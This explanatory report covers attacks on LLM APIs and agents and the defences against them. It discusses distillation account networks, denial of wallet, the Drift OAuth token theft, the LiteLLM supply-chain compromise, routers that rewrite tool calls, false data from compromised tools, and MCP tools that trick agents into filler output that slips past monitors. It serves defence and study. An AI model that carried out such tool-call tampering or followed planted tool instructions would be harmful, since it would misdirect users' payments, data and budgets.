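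Anthropic had described similar networks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. In a later case, 5,380 accounts relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day.

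Providers therefore need limits that cover everything one person or company pays for. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. A provider can put such accounts under a single quota, so that an attacker gains nothing by opening another account. Wang, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that using several identities can get around limits on accounts but not limits on the paying customer.

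Attackers can still get around limits on the payer by using stolen payment cards or free accounts, which have no payer to identify. If an attacker steals an API key, their requests use up the quota of the customer who pays for it. A limit on the payer can also restrict the honest customers of a company that resells access through one account.

Providers can make fake accounts more expensive by requiring a verified phone number or a deposit. OpenAI tightened its registration checks after the July campaign, but the problem has continued. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the company said in November it was acting each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying its models.

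### When the service stays up and the bill rises

Many cloud services start extra machines automatically when demand rises. This helps when the demand is legitimate, but the software that adds machines can't distinguish legitimate demand from an attack. The service keeps working during an attack, but its owner has to pay for the additional machines, an outcome known as denial of wallet.

Suppose a company normally runs two of the eight-accelerator machines used in the eight-minute intrusion, which cost $32.77 an hour each. If an attack makes it run 20 for a weekend, the 18 extra machines cost about $590 an hour, or $28,300 over 48 hours. Setting a maximum of five machines reduces the extra cost to about $4,700, but users have to wait again once all five are full.

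Customers who pay by the token face the same problem even though they run no machines. Coralogix describes a company whose OpenAI bill rose from about $2,000 a month to $45,000 after 215,000 abusive requests over 48 hours added $43,000. That is only about 75 requests a minute, at an average of 20 cents each, so a defence designed for traffic floods would probably not have been triggered.

Billing alerts often arrive too late to prevent such losses. Coralogix says costs on Bedrock can take up to 24 hours to appear in AWS's cost reports. At the rate in the OpenAI case, a 24-hour delay would allow another $21,500 in charges.

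A gateway can calculate costs much sooner from the tokens in each request and answer:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 100,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer costs 21 cents. The gateway adds up these costs for each key and rejects new requests when the total reaches a spending cap.

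Requests still in progress may push the total above the cap. For example, 40 requests that can each generate another 32,768 tokens can add about $13 at these prices. Limiting how many requests a customer can run at once therefore also limits how far they can overspend.

A spending cap can help an attacker who wants to stop the service. If an application has one monthly budget for all its users, an attacker who spends it on the first day shuts out everyone else for the rest of the month. Separate daily budgets for each user reduce the damage. A company whose users all share one provider key has to label each request with the user's identity to set these budgets. The company can also warn its staff before the cap takes effect. Coralogix suggests an alert when the cost per request doubles from its daily average or one session costs ten times the average, though these thresholds are only starting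 points.

Some companies send requests to a second provider when the first one fails or reaches its limit. This helps during an outage at one provider, but the second may be overloaded too if many other companies switch to it at the same time. The second provider also receives the users' prompts, so the company has to trust it with the same data. Another option is to run a smaller model on the company's own servers, although its answers may be worse.

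Switching providers during an attack can also increase the bill, because the hostile requests move along with the legitimate ones. The company therefore needs to check its limits before choosing a provider and apply one spending cap across both providers. Otherwise, an attacker who has used up the budget at the first provider can start on a new budget at the second.

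## What a compromised API lets an attacker do to an agent

Quotas and spending caps limit the bill an attacker can run up, but not what an agent can do with the company's mailbox or bank account.

An attacker who compromises a chatbot's API can read conversations or change the answers. Changed answers can do real harm, since someone may follow false medical or financial advice, but a person still has to read the answer and act on it. With an agent, software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, so an attacker who compromises one of the agent's APIs can cause actions such as a payment or a file deletion. The services involved will treat these actions as the user's own.

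Suppose a shop uses an assistant to handle refunds. When a customer complains, the assistant reads the email and looks up the customer's order and bank account in the shop's records. It then sends the refund through a payment service and replies to the customer. To do this, it needs access to the shop's email, customer records and payment service.

### How an agent gets its authority

When the shop's owner connects the assistant to the mailbox, the mail service lists permissions, such as reading and sending mail, and the owner approves them once. The service then issues an access token to the assistant. From then on, the service checks the token and doesn't require the owner's approval again. This arrangement is called delegated authority.

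The token determines what the assistant may do, but the mail service cannot check why the assistant is doing it. If the token permits sending mail, the service will send a message whether the owner wanted it, the model got it wrong, or an attacker wrote it.

Access tokens often expire within hours, so many services also issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens. The assistant can then answer emails overnight without asking the owner to log in again. A thief who has both tokens can also keep renewing access until someone revokes them.

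An attacker can use this authority by stealing the agent's tokens, controlling the route between the agent and its model, or controlling a tool the agent calls.

### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift theft

The theft of August 2025 began at Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

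The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said the attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Investigators found only limited reconnaissance of Salesloft's and Drift's own systems in those months. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' services. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

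The attacker used the tokens on Salesforce from at least 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, Google, 2025) describes how the attacker counted the records of each type in a company's Salesforce account, then exported large volumes of data, including users' details and support cases. The attacker deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the query logs survived.

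Google's investigators believe that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing data. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support cases. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched its stolen data and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving the tokens but replaced them all.

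On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

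Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. Neither figure is a reliable count of victims, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and other companies may not have announced their losses.

The theft did not depend on Drift being an AI product. The attacker didn't have to trick the chat agent or even send it a message, and the same method would have worked on a calendar app with the same tokens. Drift was a valuable target because it held working tokens for hundreds of other companies. A company that runs agents for many customers is in the same position, and its agents may need far more access than a calendar app does.

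In the refund example, a thief with the assistant's tokens could copy the mailbox and the customer records even while the assistant was switched off. If the payment token allowed new payments, the thief could also send money. The model's safety training would make no difference because the thief wouldn't be using the model. But the thief could do only what the tokens permitted. The Drift attacker, for example, could reach Google accounts connected to Drift but no others in the same company.

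### The route to the model

Many agents reach their models through what researchers often call a router, a gateway that offers several providers at one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router issues its own credentials to customers and forwards their requests through its own accounts with the model providers.

The connections on both sides are normally encrypted, but the router has to decrypt each message before forwarding it. It can therefore read and change all the prompts, tool calls and tool results. The agent's software has no way to check that a tool call is the one the model produced.

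A coding agent can run commands and install software on a programmer's own computer, so an altered tool call runs with the programmer's authority.

In the refund example, the model might correctly ask the payment tool to send $40 to the customer's account. A malicious router could replace the account number with the attacker's, and the assistant's software would send the $40 there. The payment tool's confirmation would go back to the model through the same router, which could restore the original number so that the model saw nothing wrong.

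### The LiteLLM compromise

Even when a company runs its own router, an attacker can get onto the route by compromising the router's software. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway downloaded over 95 million times a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). Download counts include every automatic installation, so the number of users is much smaller.

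LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March, they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and followed it 13 minutes later with version 1.82.8.

Both versions had malicious code in the gateway program. The second also installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody started the gateway. The code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found, and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Paganini attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and says the code could also spread through a cluster and install a backdoor.

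According to a timeline by the security company Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malicious code at 11:48 UTC because it crashed their system. The attackers had mistakenly written the code so that it started too many copies of itself.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39. That would mean PyPI blocked them at about 11:19, half an hour before the compromise was discovered, according to Integrity360's timeline. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload, which fits the other evidence better. LiteLLM's own advice also covers anyone who installed the software before 16:00.

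Anyone who installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version could have received the malicious code. Anyone who installed an agent framework or another package that depended on LiteLLM could have received it too. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because its developers had specified an exact version of every package in it.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM's account is more convincing because the malicious versions appeared on PyPI under LiteLLM's real name. Help Net Security also says the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. Code inside a gateway could have had that access, but the published accounts describe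 stolen secrets and don't mention altered replies.

### Routers that alter replies

Some routers do alter replies. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 routers from online shops, including sellers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers touched AWS keys that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it.

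Nine routers out of 428 is about 2%. The sample consists of free services and resellers, so the figure is weak evidence about established gateway companies. It may also be too low for the sample itself, because some routers hid what they were doing. A quick test with an agent that asks for approval would have missed two of them. Help Net Security reports that one began to alter commands only after 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

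An honest router can also expose its customers if it buys its access from someone else. A request may pass through several routers, any of which can alter the reply, but the customer usually knows only the first. To study these chains, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens.

The researchers also set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. About 2 billion tokens passed through these relays, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions came from 398 projects or computers and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking anyone.

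A criminal in the researchers' place could have sent commands to those machines. Buying resold access to a model therefore puts the buyer at risk, as well as the owner of a stolen key. The 91% probably overstates how often programmers in general let Codex run without approval, since people who use cheap relays may also be less careful about other settings.

### Do agents notice an altered reply?

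In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They recorded the models' replies while the agents worked on three real programming tasks, then replayed the recordings with one harmful tool call inserted at a random step. Replaying the same replies ensured that any change came from the inserted call, not from variation in the model's answers.

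The researchers wrote 400 harmful calls, which ran malicious code, copied private data, added bugs or brought in malicious packages. They ran each call with three tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. Some versions replaced the model's reply with the harmful call. Others kept the reply and added the call, and some of these also rewrote the model's explanation to match.

None of the agents blocked a single harmful call, even in several settings that should have been safer. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is meant only to read files, but in this test the restriction was just an instruction to the model in the prompt, so the router could bypass it by inserting a tool call without involving the model. Other settings asked a model to review each action first, but the review request went through the same router. When Fu and colleagues sent the review requests directly to the model's provider,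 the reviews stopped some of the calls.

The agents also mostly completed their original tasks. In a test of Claude Code with four different models, the success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A programmer who checked only whether the agent finished the job would therefore often miss the attack.

Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode because it asks a person to approve actions, so their result doesn't cover users who read every command before it runs. These users might still approve a harmful command if the router rewrote the explanation to make the command look reasonable.

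In this attack, a router changes the model's reply after the model has finished, so even a model that always behaves correctly gives no protection. Prompt injection is different because developers can train a model to ignore instructions that an attacker hides in the text it reads.

### Tools that mislead the agent

An attacker who controls a tool has less access than one who controls the router, because the tool receives only what the agent sends it. But the agent reads the tool's output and may base its next action on it.

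The attacker can break into an existing tool or publish a new one and wait for people to install it. *MalTool* (2026) describes a system that asks a coding model to write malicious tools and keeps asking until a test confirms they work. An attacker therefore needs little programming skill. A malicious tool may do its advertised job, so its user has no reason to remove it.

One obvious attack is to hide instructions in the API's responses. Agents have become much better at resisting these. *Agent Data Injection* (2026), a blog article about a paper by Choi and colleagues, puts the success rate at 0.0% to 0.7% on modern agents. At 0.7%, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about seven times, so a low rate is less reassuring for a company whose agents read thousands of messages a day than for one user.

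Choi and colleagues are more concerned about false data. In the refund example, an attacker who had compromised the customer-records service could return their own bank account number as the customer's. The reply would contain no instruction that the model could resist. The assistant would look up the account, send the refund there and tell the customer that the money was on its way.

The records service never had permission to make payments, but the attacker could still cause one because the assistant did. Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker misleads into using authority the attacker lacks.

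### Tools that keep the agent busy

A malicious tool can also waste the agent's time and its owner's money. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified Model Context Protocol tool servers to do this. Each server still returned the correct result, but first it instructed the agent to make the request in several numbered steps and to include a long list of filler text in each one. If the agent shortened the list, the server told it to try again.

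Earlier attacks on answer length mostly tried to lengthen a single reply, so the limit on output tokens per reply also limited the damage. A tool can make the agent generate many replies:

total output ≤ number of replies × maximum tokens per reply

Zhou and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per reply and generally used six tool calls, for a maximum of about 98,000 tokens. Their attack averaged 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task across six models and two sets of tasks.

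The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, whose average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest was about 66-fold, for ByteDance's Seed-32B, from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. Seed-32B generated more tokens under attack than Mistral Large, and its proportional increase was smaller only because its normal answers were longer. The total number of tokens is therefore a better guide to the cost than the proportional increase.

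At $10 per million output tokens, a lookup that needs 200 tokens costs 0.2 cents, while one that needs 60,000 costs 60 cents. If the refund assistant made 500 lookups a day, the output would cost $300 a day instead of $1. The shop would also pay for the input that the agent resends with every call.

The attack also slowed down other users of the same server. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 queries at a time on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. The attack raised peak KV cache usage from usually under 1% to between 35% and 74%. Other work on the machine ran at about half its normal speed on average, with slowdowns ranging from 35% to 66% depending on the model and tasks.

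The owner might not notice because the agent usually still gave the right answer. On one set of tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 succeeded 98.1% of the time with normal tools, and 96.2% of the attacks on it produced both long output and a correct answer. That figure was lower for other models, down to 76%. Programs monitoring the agent's behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacks, probably because they checked for dangerous or irrelevant content and the extra calls seemed to be part of the task. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the cost, but the attack still used most of what they allowed.

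These tests all ran in a simulator with prepared tool replies and tasks that needed only one tool. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a commercial agent would stop sooner, or lose more time because it has more tools to call.

### How much of this is ordinary API security?

A sceptic could argue that none of these dangers needs a new category. OAuth tokens were worth stealing before agents existed. The malicious LiteLLM releases stole the same kinds of secrets that attackers steal through other popular packages, and a malicious router is a familiar kind of untrustworthy intermediary. The confused deputy is also an old problem.

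This argument is right about how attackers get in. Salesloft needed to protect its GitHub account and its customers' tokens whether or not Drift contained a language model. Attackers could still easily steal from a company that treated agent security as a separate subject and neglected these basics.

The argument is weaker on what happens next. An ordinary refund program reads an account number and an amount from fixed places in a reply and ignores everything else. Like an agent, it would accept a false account number, but an attacker couldn't make it search the mailbox, because nobody wrote code for that. An agent can use any of its tools in response to what it reads, and the attacker doesn't have to know which tools it has.

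This also makes some normal checks less useful. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a malicious plugin for agents to a malicious package on PyPI. A company can check a file's hash to confirm that nobody has changed it, but it can't use the hash to predict how a model will respond to the text inside.

Agents also combine permissions that companies used to keep apart. Suppose the payment service emails a confirmation code before it sends money to a new account. The code protects the shop from a thief who can reach only the payment service, but not from one who controls an assistant that can also read the mailbox and fetch the code.

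Speed is a smaller difference. In Fu and colleagues' tests, agents took roughly 15 to 50 seconds per step. At 20 seconds, an agent takes 180 steps an hour, so an owner who checks on it after a few hours may find hundreds of actions to review. An employee given the same strange requests might have questioned the first one. But attackers can also move quickly without an agent, as the Drift thief did with ordinary export tools.

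The remaining difference is in the logs. Stolen passwords have always made intruders look like legitimate users, and Google told Drift's customers to look for unusual activity by the account that Drift used in Salesforce. With a stolen token, there may at least be an unfamiliar network address or a sudden large export. If the attacker works through the agent, the action comes from the usual machine and the usual account. Here is what the shop's investigators could expect to find after a fraudulent refund:

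| How the attacker did it | Model provider's log | Assistant's own log | Payment service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a stolen token | Nothing | Nothing | A valid payment, perhaps from an unfamiliar address |
| Changed the reply at the router | The correct account number | The attacker's account number | A valid payment from the assistant's usual address |
| Returned false data from the records service | The attacker's account number | The attacker's account number | A valid payment from the assistant's usual address |

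The payment service's log is identical in the last two cases. An investigator could tell them apart by comparing the provider's log with the assistant's. But a router uses its own account with the provider, so to get the provider's log, which could expose the fraud, the shop would have to ask the router's operator.

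## Protecting the APIs an agent depends on

A shop needs separate defences for its assistant's tokens, the route to the model and the tools. Even if a thief can't use the tokens, the shop can still lose money if a router changes an account number or a records service returns a false one.

### Making a stolen token less useful

Developers call a token's permissions scopes. The refund assistant has to read and send mail but not delete it, so its token can omit the deletion scope, and a thief who steals the token can't use it to delete mail. But scopes are often broader than the task. A scope that allows payments may cover both a $40 refund and a $40,000 transfer. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a program ask for narrower permission, such as a single payment of up to $40 to a particular account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post about agents' credentials,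 describes the extension as a response to scopes that are too coarse.

Scopes are harder to choose for an agent than for an ordinary program. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. This is a bigger problem for a general office assistant than for the refund assistant, whose needs are fairly predictable.

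Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token. The Drift thief used stolen tokens for at least ten days, but one-hour access tokens would have expired on the first day. Short lifetimes don't help if the thief also has the refresh token, so some services replace the refresh token every time a program uses it. If the agent and a thief both have a copy, whoever uses it second presents a token that no longer works. The service can treat that as a sign of theft and cancel access for both.

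A service can also tie a token to a secret key, using a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The service that issues the token puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the software signs a short statement of the request's destination and time, and the receiving service checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who has only the token can't produce the signature.

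DPoP might not have stopped the Drift thief, who had broken into the AWS environment where Drift's tokens were stored. If Drift had kept the private keys in files next to the tokens, the thief could have copied both. Hardware that signs requests without releasing the key would have forced the thief to keep working through Drift's own systems.

### How Okta blocked a stolen Drift token

Okta, which sells login-management software, was a Drift customer. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token and failed because Okta allowed connections to Salesforce only from approved network addresses. Okta found the attempts in its logs and later matched them to details Google had published about the attacker. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop there had been a "short burst of attempts".

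This is a single case, and Okta had an interest in announcing that it had escaped. But Okta credits a Salesforce feature rather than one of its own products, which makes its account more convincing. The case is also rare evidence of a defence working against a real attacker instead of in a laboratory.

The restriction took considerable work, because Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses so that Salesforce would accept their connections too. Okta wants the same protection on all the online services it uses, but many vendors don't offer it. The company that runs the agent also has to publish the addresses it uses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* notes that Drift had published its addresses before the attack, so other Drift customers could have set up the same restriction in Salesforce.

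Address restrictions work well for an agent that runs in one data centre and badly for one on a laptop that moves between networks. They may also fail against an intruder inside the agent's own systems. If the Drift thief had sent the requests from Drift's machines, the address might have been an approved one.

### Recording both the user and the agent

According to NIST's post, people commonly give an agent their own password. NIST objects to this because the agent's actions then cannot be distinguished from the user's.

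Token exchange, another OAuth extension, avoids this. The agent presents the user's token with its own credential and receives a new token for one service. The new token can name both the user and the agent, so the payment service can record that the refund assistant made a payment on behalf of the shop's owner. If the assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, another exchange can add the second agent's name and remove permissions that agent doesn't need.

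The shop can then cut off the assistant without locking out the owner. An investigator can also tell which payments the assistant made, though not whether someone misled it into making them.

### Securing the route to the model

An agent that connects directly to its model's provider avoids malicious routers. An administrator can set the provider's address where neither the user nor the agent can change it, and the software can check the server's certificate to confirm that the server controls that address. A valid certificate doesn't show that a router is trustworthy, since a malicious router can have one for its own address.

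Companies that need a gateway can run their own, but then they have to keep malicious code out of its software. They can pin its packages, which means setting the installer to accept only one exact version of each, preferably with a matching hash. Pinned versions protected users of LiteLLM's official container image from the malicious releases. But pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves an update.

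A provider could sign its replies so that the agent's software can detect any changes a router makes. The software would check the signature with the provider's public key before carrying out a tool call, and the check would fail if a router had changed, for example, an account number. The signature would have to cover the request as well as the reply. Otherwise, a router could alter the request and pass on the provider's signed reply to the altered version, or reuse an old signed reply. Many routers also convert replies from one provider's format to another's, so they would have to deliver the signed original too.

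It's unclear whether any major provider offers signatures that customers can check in this way. Until a provider documents them, its customers should assume that a router can change a reply without the agent detecting it.

The remaining option is to limit what an altered reply can do. NIST's post suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. The sandbox restricts the commands themselves, including any that a router inserts. Telling the model to be careful would not restrict commands it never wrote, as Fu and colleagues found with Claude Code's plan mode.

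### Keeping secrets and decisions away from the model

Each tool should have its own credential. If the shop's records service and payment service both accepted the same token, an attacker who controlled the records service could reuse that token to send money.

The agent's software can also keep credentials out of the model's input by using a credential broker, a separate program that stores them and makes calls for the agent. In the refund example, the model outputs a request for a $40 refund on a specific order. The broker checks the request against the shop's rules, attaches the payment token, calls the payment service, and returns the result without the token. An attacker who gets the model to output all of its input still doesn't get the token.

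In a response to NIST's concept paper, the company Project Navi proposes a design of this type for programming agents. The design puts the agent, the broker and the program that runs privileged commands in three separate containers and treats the agent as untrusted. This is a proposal, so it doesn't show how well brokers stop attacks in practice. A broker is also an attractive target because it holds all the credentials.

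A broker alone can't stop an agent from making a permitted request for a bad reason, so its rules have to cover the content of the request. Checking that an account number has the right number of digits won't catch an attacker's real account. The broker could compare the number with the account that paid for the order, provided it doesn't get that information from the compromised records service. Better still, the shop could use a payment function that only returns money to the original card. The assistant would never supply an account number, so a false one would have no effect.

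NIST took a similar position in ten design principles for agent identity, published in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They call for deterministic access decisions, meaning the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. A second language model making those decisions can't guarantee that, and an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

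### Limits on calls and human approval

A refund normally needs a few lookups, one payment and one email. The assistant's software could limit each complaint to one payment and ten model replies, which would stop a compromised tool from causing repeated payments for the same complaint.

An agent can still waste money when its replies are limited. If each reply used 16,384 output tokens, the maximum in Zhou and colleagues' tests of malicious tools, ten replies would cost $1.64 at $10 per million tokens. If this happened with 500 complaints in a day, the output would cost $819. The shop therefore also needs a spending cap.

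The software can ask a person for approval before taking actions that are hard to reverse. If the assistant makes 500 refunds a day and an employee needs 15 seconds to check each one, the checks take about two hours. If only 20 of those refunds need approval, because they are unusually large or go to a new account, the checks take five minutes.

People also stop reading requests that arrive constantly, which NIST's post calls consent fatigue. The post compares this to attacks in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. The comparison is plausible, but the post gives no figures for how often people approve an agent's harmful requests.

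Approving a plan once, before the agent starts, may reduce interruptions. NIST mentions model providers working on such "flight plans". The approval offers little protection unless the software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

On the approval screen, the broker should display the amount and recipient from the request it is about to send. The screen shouldn't rely on the model's explanation, because a malicious router can rewrite it.

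### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, Anthropic (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits, although this includes automatic downloads. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, which offers the tool's functions to agents. An authorisation server checks the user's identity and issues tokens.

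Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, sets out the steps for a tool reached over the internet:

1. The agent's software sends a request to the MCP server without a token. The server refuses it and tells the software where to find a document that lists the authorisation servers it trusts.
2. The software reads that document and then the authorisation server's own description of how to contact it.
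3. The software identifies itself to the authorisation server. The two may have a prior arrangement, or the software can give a web address where the authorisation server will find a description of it.
4. The software creates a random secret and opens the user's browser. It sends the authorisation server a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the MCP server.
5. The user approves the request, and the browser returns a one-time code.
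6. The software checks that the code came from the expected authorisation server. It then exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
7. The software attaches the token to every request. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is meant for it.

Someone who intercepts the one-time code can't use it without the secret in step 4. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this protection, and the software must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't support it.

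The last check stops a malicious MCP server from using a token it receives to access another server. For the same reason, an MCP server that calls another API must get a separate token for that API and must not forward the user's.

If the agent later needs more permission, the MCP server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The agent's software can then send the user back to approve it. The software should request its existing scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose them. An agent's token can therefore gain permissions over a long task, and the flow has no step for removing them afterwards.

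### What the protocol leaves to implementers

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a developer can follow the standard and publish a server with no login. These steps also don't apply to tools on the user's own computer that communicate through the standard local connection, which take their credentials from the computer's settings. The standard recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them, and it doesn't cover how an authorisation server checks users.

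The check in step 6 also has a gap. The software compares the authorisation server's name with the one it expected, but authorisation servers don't yet have to send their names. If a server neither sends its name nor announces that it will, the software continues without the check. The standard's developers expect to make the name compulsory in a future version.

The largest omission is that nothing in MCP determines whether the user still wants a call that the agent makes. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) follows an assistant that fetches a document from a company's file store and points out that the user consents only once. The agent may later make hundreds of calls that the user never pictured, each with a valid token.

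Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* adds that the standard doesn't cover the agent's own identity, decisions about individual requests, delegation or audit records. Tigera is a security vendor, but the refund example supports its point. An MCP server for payments could perform every check correctly and still send $40 to the attacker, because the assistant's token allows payments.

### Revoking access and restoring service

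A company can revoke only the tokens it knows about. For each agent, it needs a list of the services the agent can reach, the permissions it has, who granted them, and where its credentials are stored, including copies in logs and settings files. The thief in the Drift breach searched stolen support cases for further credentials, and revoking Drift's own tokens didn't protect those.

The company should first stop the agent, then cancel the refresh tokens and the user's underlying approval, and then cancel any access tokens that still work. If it cancels an access token while the refresh token still works, the thief can get a new access token. These steps aren't enough if the thief has stolen the key that signs tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which intruders used such a key to forge tokens and took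 more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

A revoked token may not stop working immediately. Some services look up every token in a central record, so they reject a revoked one at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster, but a revoked token then works until it expires. If it has five minutes left, an agent that takes 20 seconds per step can still complete 15 steps. For these tokens, a short lifetime limits the damage both before and after a compromise is discovered.

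The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the organisations whose comments to NIST supported separate identities for agents and "machine-speed revocation". Okta also promotes a common standard that would let one service warn others about a stolen token and cancel it on all of them, but only if they had adopted the standard.

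Before restoring the agent, the company has to block the route the thief used to get in and look for anything the thief left behind, such as new users or mail-forwarding rules. It can then issue new tokens and restore permissions gradually. The refund assistant could first read mail and draft replies, then start paying refunds again after the shop has checked its recent payments.

The theft of OAuth tokens can take a product offline for some time. On 2 September 2025, almost two weeks after Drift's tokens for Salesforce were revoked, Salesloft announced that it would take Drift offline to review its security. The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025) reports that the chatbot would disappear from customers' websites in the meantime. A company that depends on an agent therefore needs another way to do the agent's work.

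### When an agent should stop

An agent also needs rules for what to do when an API or a safety check fails. It can usually continue with work that is easy to undo, but it should stop before an action that depends on the failed part. For the refund assistant, the rules might look like this:

| What fails | What the assistant can do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Model's API | Save its progress and wait | Switch to a provider the shop hasn't approved |
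| Customer-records service | Answer general questions | Take an account number from the customer's email |
| Payment service, after the assistant has sent a payment | Check whether the payment went through | Send a second payment |
| Safety check or approval system | Read mail and draft replies | Send mail or pay refunds |
| Activity log | Read mail and draft replies | Take any action it can't record |

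Payments are easy to get wrong because programs often retry failed calls automatically. If a payment succeeded but the confirmation was lost, a retry pays the customer twice. The software can give each payment a unique number so the payment service can detect and ignore repeats.

These rules let an attacker stop refunds by blocking or delaying the safety check. For a shop, late refunds are usually better than fraudulent ones. But some tasks, such as moving customer records between databases, are dangerous to leave half finished. For these, an agent needs a safe point to return to before it stops.

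### OWASP's list and NIST's work

OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025, with contributions from over 100 researchers and practitioners. Its entry on identity and privilege abuse covers leaked credentials. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* adds examples such as an agent that passes all its permissions to a helper with a much smaller job. Another entry in the OWASP list covers supply chain risks, including malicious tools and gateway software. The entries on goal hijacking and tool misuse cover agents that attackers trick into harmful actions.

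OWASP starts from attacks, while NIST's project on agent identity focuses more narrowly on how a service can tell which agent is calling, for whom, and with what permission. The concept paper also includes questions about prompt injection and suggests tracking where an agent's data came from. But the standards it lists mainly control access to tools and data, and none would let the refund assistant confirm that a router had not changed the model's reply.

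A company could use OWASP's list to check for types of attack it has overlooked, and NIST's work to decide how to issue and record credentials. Neither ranks defences by how many attacks they prevent.

NIST's advice is also unfinished. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten of its design principles. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practical guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments".
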